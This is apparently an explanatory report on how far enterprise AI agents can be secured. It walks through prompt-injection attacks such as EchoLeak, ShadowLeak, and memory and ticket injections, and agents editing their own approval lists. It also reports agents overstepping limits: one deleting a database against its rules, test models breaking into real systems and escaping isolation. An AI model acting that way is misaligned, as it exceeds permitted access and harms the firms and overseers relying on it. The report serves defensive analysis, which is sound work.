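# How far general-purpose AI agents can be secured in enterprise environments

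## What enterprise AI agents are and why they are hard to secure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and using software tools over several steps. While a chatbot can explain how to request a refund, an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. Firms now connect agents to email, files, code and payment systems. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect the real world and asks industry how to secure them.

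Chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a firm's security, worry mainly that outsiders can manipulate an agent and that an agent can exceed its task even when nobody manipulates it. Specialists disagree about the remedy. Some would block agents or limit them tightly, some rely on models that resist manipulation, some want one general security design around the model, and others would secure each business task separately.

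### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. A harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, turns that text into action. A tool is a function or connected service that the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tool definitions and writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The host software runs the request and returns the result to the model. The result becomes part of the model's input, so anything a tool returns, including a stranger's email, can influence the next request.

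Most useful tools require a login. A credential is the password, key or token that proves the caller's identity to a service, and a connector is the software that links an agent to an outside service such as a mailbox or an accounting system. Developers once had to build a separate connector for every data source. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard (MCP). The owner of some data or tool runs a server, and any AI application that follows the protocol can connect to it. MCP was the de facto standard by May 2026, according to the US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

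The protocol makes authorisation optional, and the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication. A revised specification was due on 28 July 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the network company Akamai expected the revision to remove several classes of vulnerability, but expected security to still depend heavily on the quality of each implementation.

A workflow is one recurring business task with known inputs, tools and permitted results, such as paying approved invoices. Developers can build an agent for a single workflow and fix its steps in advance. A general-purpose agent takes on whatever task a user describes, with no fixed list of steps, so the same agent might summarise contracts and then reorganise a shared drive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the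 UK, advises organisations to consider possibly lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks.

### An invoice agent meets a renewal notice

An agent in a firm's accounts department can read email from suppliers, check each invoice against its purchase order, and pay it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs from a company that sells agents, uses an invoice agent to show how agents differ from the two kinds of worker that firms already know how to control.

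An employee, conventional software and an AI agent would all pay a routine invoice. The employee reviews and submits it, the software matches it against fixed rules, and the agent interprets it and calls the approved tools. They respond differently when invoice processing depends on a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks a manager. The software stops because no rule covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish its work, and try to pay for it.

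The payment system might allow an agent to renew a contract because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But a renewal has legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. OpenAI's test is whether the renewal is part of the agent's task, and access to the payment system doesn't settle that. The flexibility that causes this problem is also the reason to use an agent. When an invoice lacks a purchase order number, an agent can search the correspondence for it, whereas fixed rules would reject the invoice.

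### One stream of text

The renewal involves no attacker, but an attacker could use supplier email to give the agent instructions, because a language model does not firmly separate instructions it should follow from data it should only read.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), from which it predicts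 the next token.

Developers mark the parts of a model's input with delimiters and with role labels such as "user" or "tool". These practices are useful, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found one reason for this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text is written, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

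Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one such vector and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

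error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the trusted and untrusted vectors differ as groups. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs one time in a hundred. Only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero, and at the model's input some overlap is certain, since the word "pay" has the same vector in a manager's instruction and in a stranger's email.

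In their proof, Pant and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the two groups overlap deeper in the network, where context has changed the vectors. Their result also rules out only a perfect guarantee and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions. The result does not apply where software outside the model decides which actions go ahead, as with a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every request against written rules.

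### The confused deputy

Attackers exploit the missing boundary through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions or misleading content in material that the agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The applicant never logs in to the recruiter's system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page or a supplier's invoice may decide what it contains, but that doesn't give them the right to redefine the task of an agent that reads it.

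Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing computer. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there. The customer had no such permission, but the compiler could not distinguish its own authority from the customer's.

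Surapani and colleagues give an example of the same failure. A user asks an agent to summarise an inbox of invoices, which requires only read access. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The finance agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment.

The login worked correctly. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines whether that caller may take a given action for a given task. The payment service could confirm that the call came from the firm's own finance agent, but it received no evidence that a stranger's email had prompted the call or that the user had asked only for a summary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." No credential was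 stolen, so defences against credential theft, such as stronger passwords and short-lived tokens, would not have helped.

Hardy's fix for the compiler was to make each file reference carry its own permission (a "capability"), so that a customer's request could draw only on the customer's rights. David C doubts that any comparable fix exists for a language model itself, calls such models "inherently confusable", and recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the whole system can do. The article also includes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier has no right to make the firm pay, so an invoice agent that had just read a supplier's email could not pay either. Applied strictly, the rule would require the firm to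 give up the agent, or at least split it into a part that reads and a part that pays.

### Three conditions for data theft

Money is only one target. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

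The invoice agent has all three from its first day. It can see purchase orders, vendors' bank details and a mailbox. Anyone who knows the address can send it email. It can write back to suppliers, so an injected instruction could make it attach a competitor's price list to an otherwise ordinary reply. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address can pass data to whoever runs the site, and a payment's reference field also delivers text to the recipient.

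Removing any one of the three prevents the attack. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the outgoing route generally the easiest to cut, since an agent without private data or outside content is often of little use. The firm could let its invoice agent draft replies and have a clerk send them. This protects the price list but does not prevent a fraudulent payment, which can happen without any secret data leaving the firm.

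A broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", covers that case. McKerchar cites it in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article from the security vendor Sophos. Under the rule, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The invoice agent does all three. McKerchar sees this as a consequence of making agents useful, not a configuration mistake, since people want agents that read their data, take in outside information and act on it. Users of general-purpose agents can also create the combination by accident. Willison objects that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and adding a harmless-looking web search may supply the one missing capability.

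### Other ways agents go wrong

Several further risks compound these, and some need no injected text.

Excessive permissions are the most common problem. The NSA describes a case in which users gave a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting service, blanket access, so a compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can use one tool to read customer records and another to send email could leak those records.

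Tools can change after a firm has approved them. In one demonstration the NSA recounts, a malicious MCP server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. An honest vendor's update can have a similar but milder effect, because many systems let a connected server gain new capabilities without asking the user again.

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an attacker who gets a false entry into those notes can keep influencing the agent long afterwards. McKerchar compares such an entry to a backdoor that loads with every new session. In the invoice agent, it might be a "corrected" bank account for a regular supplier, still there months after someone deleted the email the attacker used to plant it.

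Agents can make errors without an attacker. These include the renewal problem described earlier and simpler faults, such as misreading an amount or repeating the same payment in a loop.

Finally, staff connect agents without approval, and a security team cannot restrict an agent it does not know about. Strict controls can make this worse. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users towards "less governed alternatives". The company has an interest in saying so, but the warning is relevant to any plan to ban agents outright.

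### Least privilege and blast radius

The standard remedy for excessive permissions is least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at several levels, which the invoice agent can illustrate. The agent can access only the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment tool. It may call the payment tool only after it has matched an invoice to an order. The tool accepts only bank accounts already on file, and amounts no larger than the order. The vendor database returns only the record the agent needs. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second gets only the access its part of the job requires.

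All of this assumes that somebody knows what the task needs. The accounts department knows what paying invoices requires and can write it down once, but a general-purpose agent gets its task from a request the user has just typed. Surapani and colleagues observe that developers are tempted to give such an agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because its value lies in its flexibility.

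An agent's blast radius is the harm it can still do with all enforced controls in place. OpenAI distinguishes this from the agent's reach, which is everything the agent can access or affect. It also defines a third measure, the most consequential action the agent can complete before a person or another system must make an independent decision. A limit built into a payment service shrinks the blast radius, but instructions in the agent's prompt do not, because a manipulated or mistaken model may ignore them.

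Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. Because the rule applies to each payment separately, a manipulated agent could make a hundred payments of $4,900 overnight and send out $490,000 without needing approval. A daily limit of $20,000 on total payments, enforced by the payment service, would cap that night's loss at $20,000, whatever the model had read.

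## Attacks and accidents so far

Security researchers carried out most of the well-documented attacks on AI agents to demonstrate product flaws. Criminals have begun sending emails aimed at AI assistants, but that doesn't mean they have stolen anything. Accidents have done more visible damage. One agent deleted a software company's database, and another posted an executive's bank balance where his staff could read it.

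### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's own emails and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an email to someone who used Copilot. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit against a language-model product in live use, meaning that the attack works without any action by the victim.

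*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how the attack worked. Copilot retrieved the text of a stranger's email from the mailbox and followed the instructions in it. Because Copilot could also read the organisation's content, it collected data from well beyond that email. It then encoded the data into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. Copilot therefore met all of Willison's conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

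Unlike an earlier Copilot flaw, EchoLeak needed no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could use the earlier flaw to make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found inside a link, in invisible characters. The data was sent only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July. In EchoLeak, the software sent the request automatically, much as an application does when it loads an image. Training staff to avoid strange links might have stopped the earlier attack, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak.

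Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Both listed it as exploitable without an account on the system or any help from the user. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could repair it centrally. It reported no known attacks on customers. The repair closed one route by which data could leave, but any assistant that reads strangers' email alongside private files still meets two of the three conditions, and its safety depends on somebody finding and closing every other route.

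A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, suggests some caution about taking comfort from "no known attacks". It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to compile reports, when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. That visit came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real victims, but a firm that searched only its own logs could have missed one.

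### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security organisations, compares eleven attacks besides EchoLeak, including the 2024 Copilot flaw. It checks each attack against five established principles of computer security. Some of these principles concern the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that must work correctly for the rest to be secure. For an agent, those parts include the operating system, the written policy and the reference monitor that enforces it, but not the model.

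| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it (of 11) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach places that the policy has not cleared | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app sent a user's conversations to an attacker's server |
| Least privilege | A component gets only the access its task needs | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, could make its whole file system reachable from the internet |
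| Complete mediation | Every request passes a check before it runs | 3 | Disguised content got past DeepSeek's input filter and led to an account takeover |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the trusted parts | 2 | Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own security settings |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misjudge prompts and misconfigure systems | 2 | A web page used a trick designed for people to make an agent run a malicious command |

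The paper's written descriptions include three failures that its table omits. They add a failure of least privilege to the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, and failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance to the attack on the code editor Cursor. With these included, least privilege failed seven times, complete mediation four times and tamper resistance three times.

The ChatGPT attack exploited the app's "Memories" feature, which stores a user's preferences between conversations. A malicious document or website could plant an instruction there that made the app send every later conversation to the attacker. Two design decisions made this possible. The app let text from strangers into a store that it treated as the user's own wishes, and it could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

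Several of the attacks exploited a gap in an existing protection. Amp kept a list of commands it could run without asking, but it could also edit the file containing that list. An attacker could therefore use text to instruct the agent to add the attacker's own command. Even a carefully written approval rule could fail in such an agent, because the agent could change it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one ordinary network command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them out using that command.

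The Cursor attack began with a malicious ticket in Jira, a program teams use to track work. The agent read the ticket and leaked credentials from the developer's computer. This worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or switched on a mode that skips most confirmations. People turn such modes on because constant prompts are tiresome. A firm therefore can't count an approval step as a control if each user can disable it.

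The invoice agent could fail in the same ways. Suppose its payment service checks every account number and amount but ignores the reference field. A manipulated agent could pay a genuine invoice to the right supplier and put another supplier's confidential price in the reference. The payment would pass every check while disclosing that price outside the firm.

The figure of eleven out of eleven for information flow is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper cites Johann Rehberger for ten of the attacks and the security company Zenity for the eleventh. It also lists EmbraceTheRed, the site where Rehberger publishes, among its author affiliations. Most of these attacks end with data leaving a system, so many failures of information flow are to be expected. The category is also loose. For Amp, the paper explains in detail how the agent could change its settings, then lists information flow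 as a second failure without identifying any data that went where it shouldn't.

The paper calls these attacks "real-world" because they worked on real software, but its case descriptions name no victims. The attacks are good evidence of how agents can fail, and the variety of products makes it unlikely that one careless vendor is to blame. They don't show how often agents fail in ordinary firms.

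### The flaws in Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. People downloaded it 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). Journalists had reported four separate security problems with it by the end of November.

Columbus covers a flaw in the Mac app that Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, disclosed on 21 September. Malicious software already running under a user's account could capture the token that controlled the agent without special permission from the operating system. Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting responsible within a day.

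Other flaws concerned the virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep each user's agent separate from everything else. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) describes a vulnerability that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. In November, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

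All four reports describe what an attacker could have done, so they count as demonstrations. Wardle's case is still instructive for firms because the attack used ordinary malicious software to take over the agent's credentials, and even a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have stopped it. Malware on a laptop is more dangerous when one token controls an agent connected to many other services. Columbus adds that corporate security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access.

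### Criminal use

Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes findings from the security companies Malwarebytes and Barracuda about phishing emails that contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. A person who opens the email cannot see the instructions, but the assistant reads them. In one example, they told an assistant that summarises email to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details.

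This fraud works even if the assistant can't make payments, because an employee who trusts its convincing summary will send the next payment to the criminal. Heaton recommends checking the original message before acting on an assistant's suggestion about payments or bank details. That should work against this trick, since the visible email contains no such request. It would not protect a firm whose invoice agent reads the email and updates the supplier's record by itself.

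The emails are real, but they are evidence only of attempted fraud. Heaton names no firm that lost money to them. The sources also have a commercial interest in the threat, since Malwarebytes and Barracuda sell protection against malicious email and Heaton works for a consultancy that sells reviews of AI access.

Attackers can also reach an agent through the software it works with. Heaton's firm points to three reports from a single week, about GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, OpenAI's Codex Cloud and a worm (malicious software that copies itself) in npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download shared code. A coding agent typically runs with the developer's own access to files, servers and keys, so anyone who gains influence over the agent may gain that access too. The agent itself did not have to be faulty in any of the three cases, so such cases are hard to prevent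 by choosing a better agent, though a firm can reduce the harm by giving the agent fewer keys.

### Accidents without an attacker

The accidents involve real losses and exposure. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, describes one at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS was using Cursor, running on a Claude model, for various support tasks when the agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring the agent but could not stop it.

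When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion is strong evidence that the controls were inadequate. The rule existed only as text in the agent's instructions, while the agent's access allowed it to delete the database. Crane was supervising the agent, but it could act without waiting for his approval.

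A different accident happened to Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, in the autumn of 2026. According to Heaton, Mac created a "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his personal finances. The agent had read-only access to his bank accounts, and Mac told it to send the report only to a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack.

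The post included Mac's bank balance, savings and largest expenses of the month. His head of product assumed that he had meant to share the company's bank balance. Mac had connected his work Slack to only one of his agents, but all of them used the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot and traces the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. Mac then disconnected everything, including his email, calendars and bank.

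Mac had sensibly given the agent read-only access to his bank account, so it could not move his money, but he had not restricted where it could send the data it read. Willison's three conditions do not quite fit this case, because no untrusted content was involved. An agent that can read private data and write to the wrong place can leak it by mistake. Information-flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and blocks the flows that the labels forbid, could have restricted the bank data to one named chat. Heaton points out that the same mistake could also send a firm's confidential email to an employee's personal channel.

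Coding agents have exposed company data on a larger scale. Heaton's firm reports that agents at more than 300 organisations published over 13,000 internal screenshots without any attack. *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (Axios, 2026) reported that a researcher found in July 2026 that the coding assistant Grok Build was sending entire code repositories to storage controlled by its maker. This appeared to be far more data than the tool needed to answer requests, and some of the code may have contained passwords and keys. The company promised to delete the data, but developers may still have had to replace every exposed credential. In November, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported that a flaw in the same tool had let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including its maker.

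In the July case, the product sent the files, so a customer could not have prevented it with better instructions to the model. Limits on which files the tool could open, or on where it could send data, would have helped.

Agents can also cause leaks through the advice they give. According to Gidi Cohen, quoted by CFOtech Australia, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent for help, and the resulting plan exposed internal and user data to people not authorised to see it. Cohen, who runs the security company Bonfy.AI, blames a lack of "data-centric guardrails". He may be right, but he also has a commercial reason to favour that diagnosis.

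In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never hid what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

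Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The distinction is reasonable, since processing invoices is very different from a hacking exercise. But in one of the company's follow-up tests, researchers edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the system was real rather than simulated. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions. A firm should therefore not rely on an agent to stop when it detects that its environment is misconfigured.

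OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal security tests got past the controls that kept them off the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and data), and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They got out through a software-package service shared by test environments that were supposed to be isolated, so a firm that isolates its agents must also restrict every service those agents share.

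### Why incident counts are weak evidence

Of the cases in this section, only the phishing emails and the npm worm involve criminals. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the eleven attacks are demonstrations, and the Muse reports describe possible attacks. The danger is still real, since EchoLeak worked against a product that companies were using and Microsoft treated it as critical. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but a CISO setting a budget also needs to know how often it happens and what it costs.

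Security vendors' incident counts depend partly on what each vendor accepts as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is not a vendor, but its public monitor of AI incidents shows the same difficulty. The monitor's entry *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) treats a chatbot flaw found by the security company Adversa AI as directly linked to harm, including stolen passwords and private chats. The entry describes what the flaw allows attackers to do but identifies no actual theft. By contrast, the OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) classes a comparable flaw as plausible future harm, because Slack fixed it before anyone documented damage.

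An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. Even so, anyone who counts the entries labelled as harmful will include Adversa AI's finding and leave out Slack's. A vendor that wants a large number can deliberately combine blocked emails, laboratory demonstrations and actual thefts in one total. A tally of published reports could also count one accident three times, because Business Insider, Cybernews and Heaton's firm all wrote about Mac's agent.

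A rise in the number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents are in use. Suppose a vendor records 200 incidents one year and 400 the next, while its customers go from using 10,000 agents to 40,000. Incidents would have doubled, but the rate would have halved, from 20 per thousand agents to 10.

Aim Security found EchoLeak, Zenity found the Cursor attack and Adversa AI found the flaw in Grok. Security companies like these look for flaws partly because a well-publicised discovery attracts customers, so the number they find depends on how hard they look. Their individual findings can still be sound. Microsoft confirmed and fixed EchoLeak, which makes that case better evidence than a vendor's total when nobody outside the company can examine the entries.

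Incident counts can also be too low, because a firm that has lost money may prefer not to disclose it, and an attack like ShadowLeak may leave no trace in the firm's own logs. The most useful reports for a CISO name the affected system, separate attempts from losses, and explain which control failed. The PocketOS account does this in a few sentences, and another firm can act on it the same day by checking whether its own agents hold credentials that can delete a database.

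## The case for blocking or tightly limiting agents

A CISO can oppose agents without knowing how often attacks succeed. A security team that can't tell which agents are running, what they can access or how to stop one has good reason to keep them away from payments and customer data. Some advisers go further and recommend blocking whole product categories.

Excessive AI access concerned 81% of the 306 CISOs and other senior security executives surveyed for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Okta and the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence ran the survey in six countries and finalised the data in June 2026. Between 45% and 47% of respondents expressed confidence on each of three points: that they know where their agents are, what the agents can connect to, and what the agents can do. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with each statement.

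Okta sells software that manages logins and permissions, and its recommendations include its own product for agents. Some of its country comparisons are also based on very few respondents. Americans made up 14% of the sample, or about 43 people. Only 12% of them, or about five people, felt fully aligned with their board on acceptable AI risk, compared with 31% of respondents across all countries.

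### What security leaders object to

Poor visibility was the most commonly named barrier to securing AI in Okta's survey, cited by 48% of respondents. Agents that employees bring from home make it worse. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes how these agents connect to work applications through OAuth grants, passwords and API keys, outside the consoles that firms use to manage agents. An OAuth grant lets one service use a person's account on another, and an administrator can usually look it up. An API key works more like a password for software. Columbus points out that an employee who gives Muse an API key creates no OAuth grant, so a security team that watches only grants will miss the connection.

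Muse keeps a record of its actions for the individual user, but Columbus found no administrator's console for the employer, no way to export the record to a firm's monitoring system, and no link to data loss prevention (DLP) software, which watches for sensitive data leaving the firm. Lorica (2026) adds in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* that these agents run on the vendor's computers, where the firm's security software can't observe them, and that audit logs attribute their work to the employee.

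Vendors can close part of this gap. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) presents a Bitdefender product that lists the AI assistants and MCP servers on a firm's Windows machines. But such an inventory would not include an agent that an employee set up on a personal phone and that runs entirely in Meta's cloud.

Another objection is that agents can act faster than firms can stop them. Firms designed their permission systems for people, who work slowly and mostly stay within their jobs. An employee may never notice an unnecessary permission, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may try it. A quarter of Okta's respondents said they treat agents exactly as they treat human identities, and 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Only 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. The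 agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Even the faster firms would have been too late to stop it, so only limits already in place can help against such quick errors.

Security leaders also find an agent's actions hard to attribute and sometimes impossible to reverse. If several agents jointly approve a mistaken payment, the firm may be unable to tell which one made the error. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor case involving an Australian gym. An AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

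Patrick Opet, the CISO of JPMorgan Chase, complained in an open letter in April 2025 that competition leads software companies to put new features ahead of security, while their customers bear the risk. One of his examples was an AI calendar service with direct access to corporate email. Vendors' default settings can also require customers to opt out of agents. Lorica reports that in mid-November 2026 OpenAI turned on Dots, its personal agents, for Enterprise customers unless an administrator opted out.

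Finally, nobody can say how much risk remains after a firm has applied its controls, so the CISO has no good estimate to give a board deciding whether to accept that risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that current tests capture real conditions only partially and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Even among Okta's respondents who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% remained highly concerned about excessive access.

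### What the official guidance tells firms to defer

The most cautious official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partner agencies released on 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

| Risk | How harm arises | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments |
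| Design and configuration | The initial setup leaves gaps | A support agent relies on old authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components, and the attacker moves on to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its owner did not intend | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one selects a malicious tool that compromises another agent |
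| Accountability | Nobody can establish who or what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment that goes wrong, and their separate logs obscure the cause |

The procurement case shows how the categories combine. Excessive privilege makes the theft possible, and weak accountability gives the attacker more time. The firm gives its agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. The attacker's payments then appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

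The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start small and expand an agent's autonomy only as evaluations support it. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

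Read literally, this rules out the invoice agent, which handles suppliers' bank details and moves money. Yet the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, and a firm that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would have little need for either. These passages could be consistent if the guidance describes an order of adoption, in which firms give agents payment tasks late and under supervision. CISA's announcement supports this softer reading, since its summary recommends limiting agents' access and autonomy but omits the rule about low-risk tasks. Firms could therefore cite the guidance either for refusing a payment agent or for running one with a clerk's approval.

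### How long a block should last

In a December 2025 note called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, Gartner, a research firm that advises many large companies, told CISOs to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. An AI browser contains an agent that can read the pages a user opens and act on sites where the user is logged in. Indirect prompt injection exploits this combination of strangers' text and the user's authority.

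A block on AI browsers is easier to enforce than a ban on all agents, because a firm can stop staff from installing particular programs. But extensions can add AI to an ordinary browser. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), a summary of Akamai's research, reports that nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions. Akamai would profit from firms' concern about this, because it has bought a company that controls AI use in browsers. Even so, blocking the browsers while ignoring the extensions leaves much of the problem in place.

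Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that experts at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. As David C argued, prompt injection has no fix like the one programmers use against SQL injection. This is a reason to doubt that products will eventually become safe enough in this important respect, as the words "for now" suggest they will.

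This weakens the case for a temporary ban as well as the case for trusting agents. A firm that postpones an ordinary program because of a known flaw can wait for the patch, but if no complete fix for prompt injection is coming, that wait will never end. The firm needs a different condition for lifting the block, such as evidence that a fully manipulated agent could cause only a loss the firm can bear. The NCSC's argument therefore supports tightly limiting what agents can do more than it supports banning them outright.

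### Whether bans drive agents out of sight

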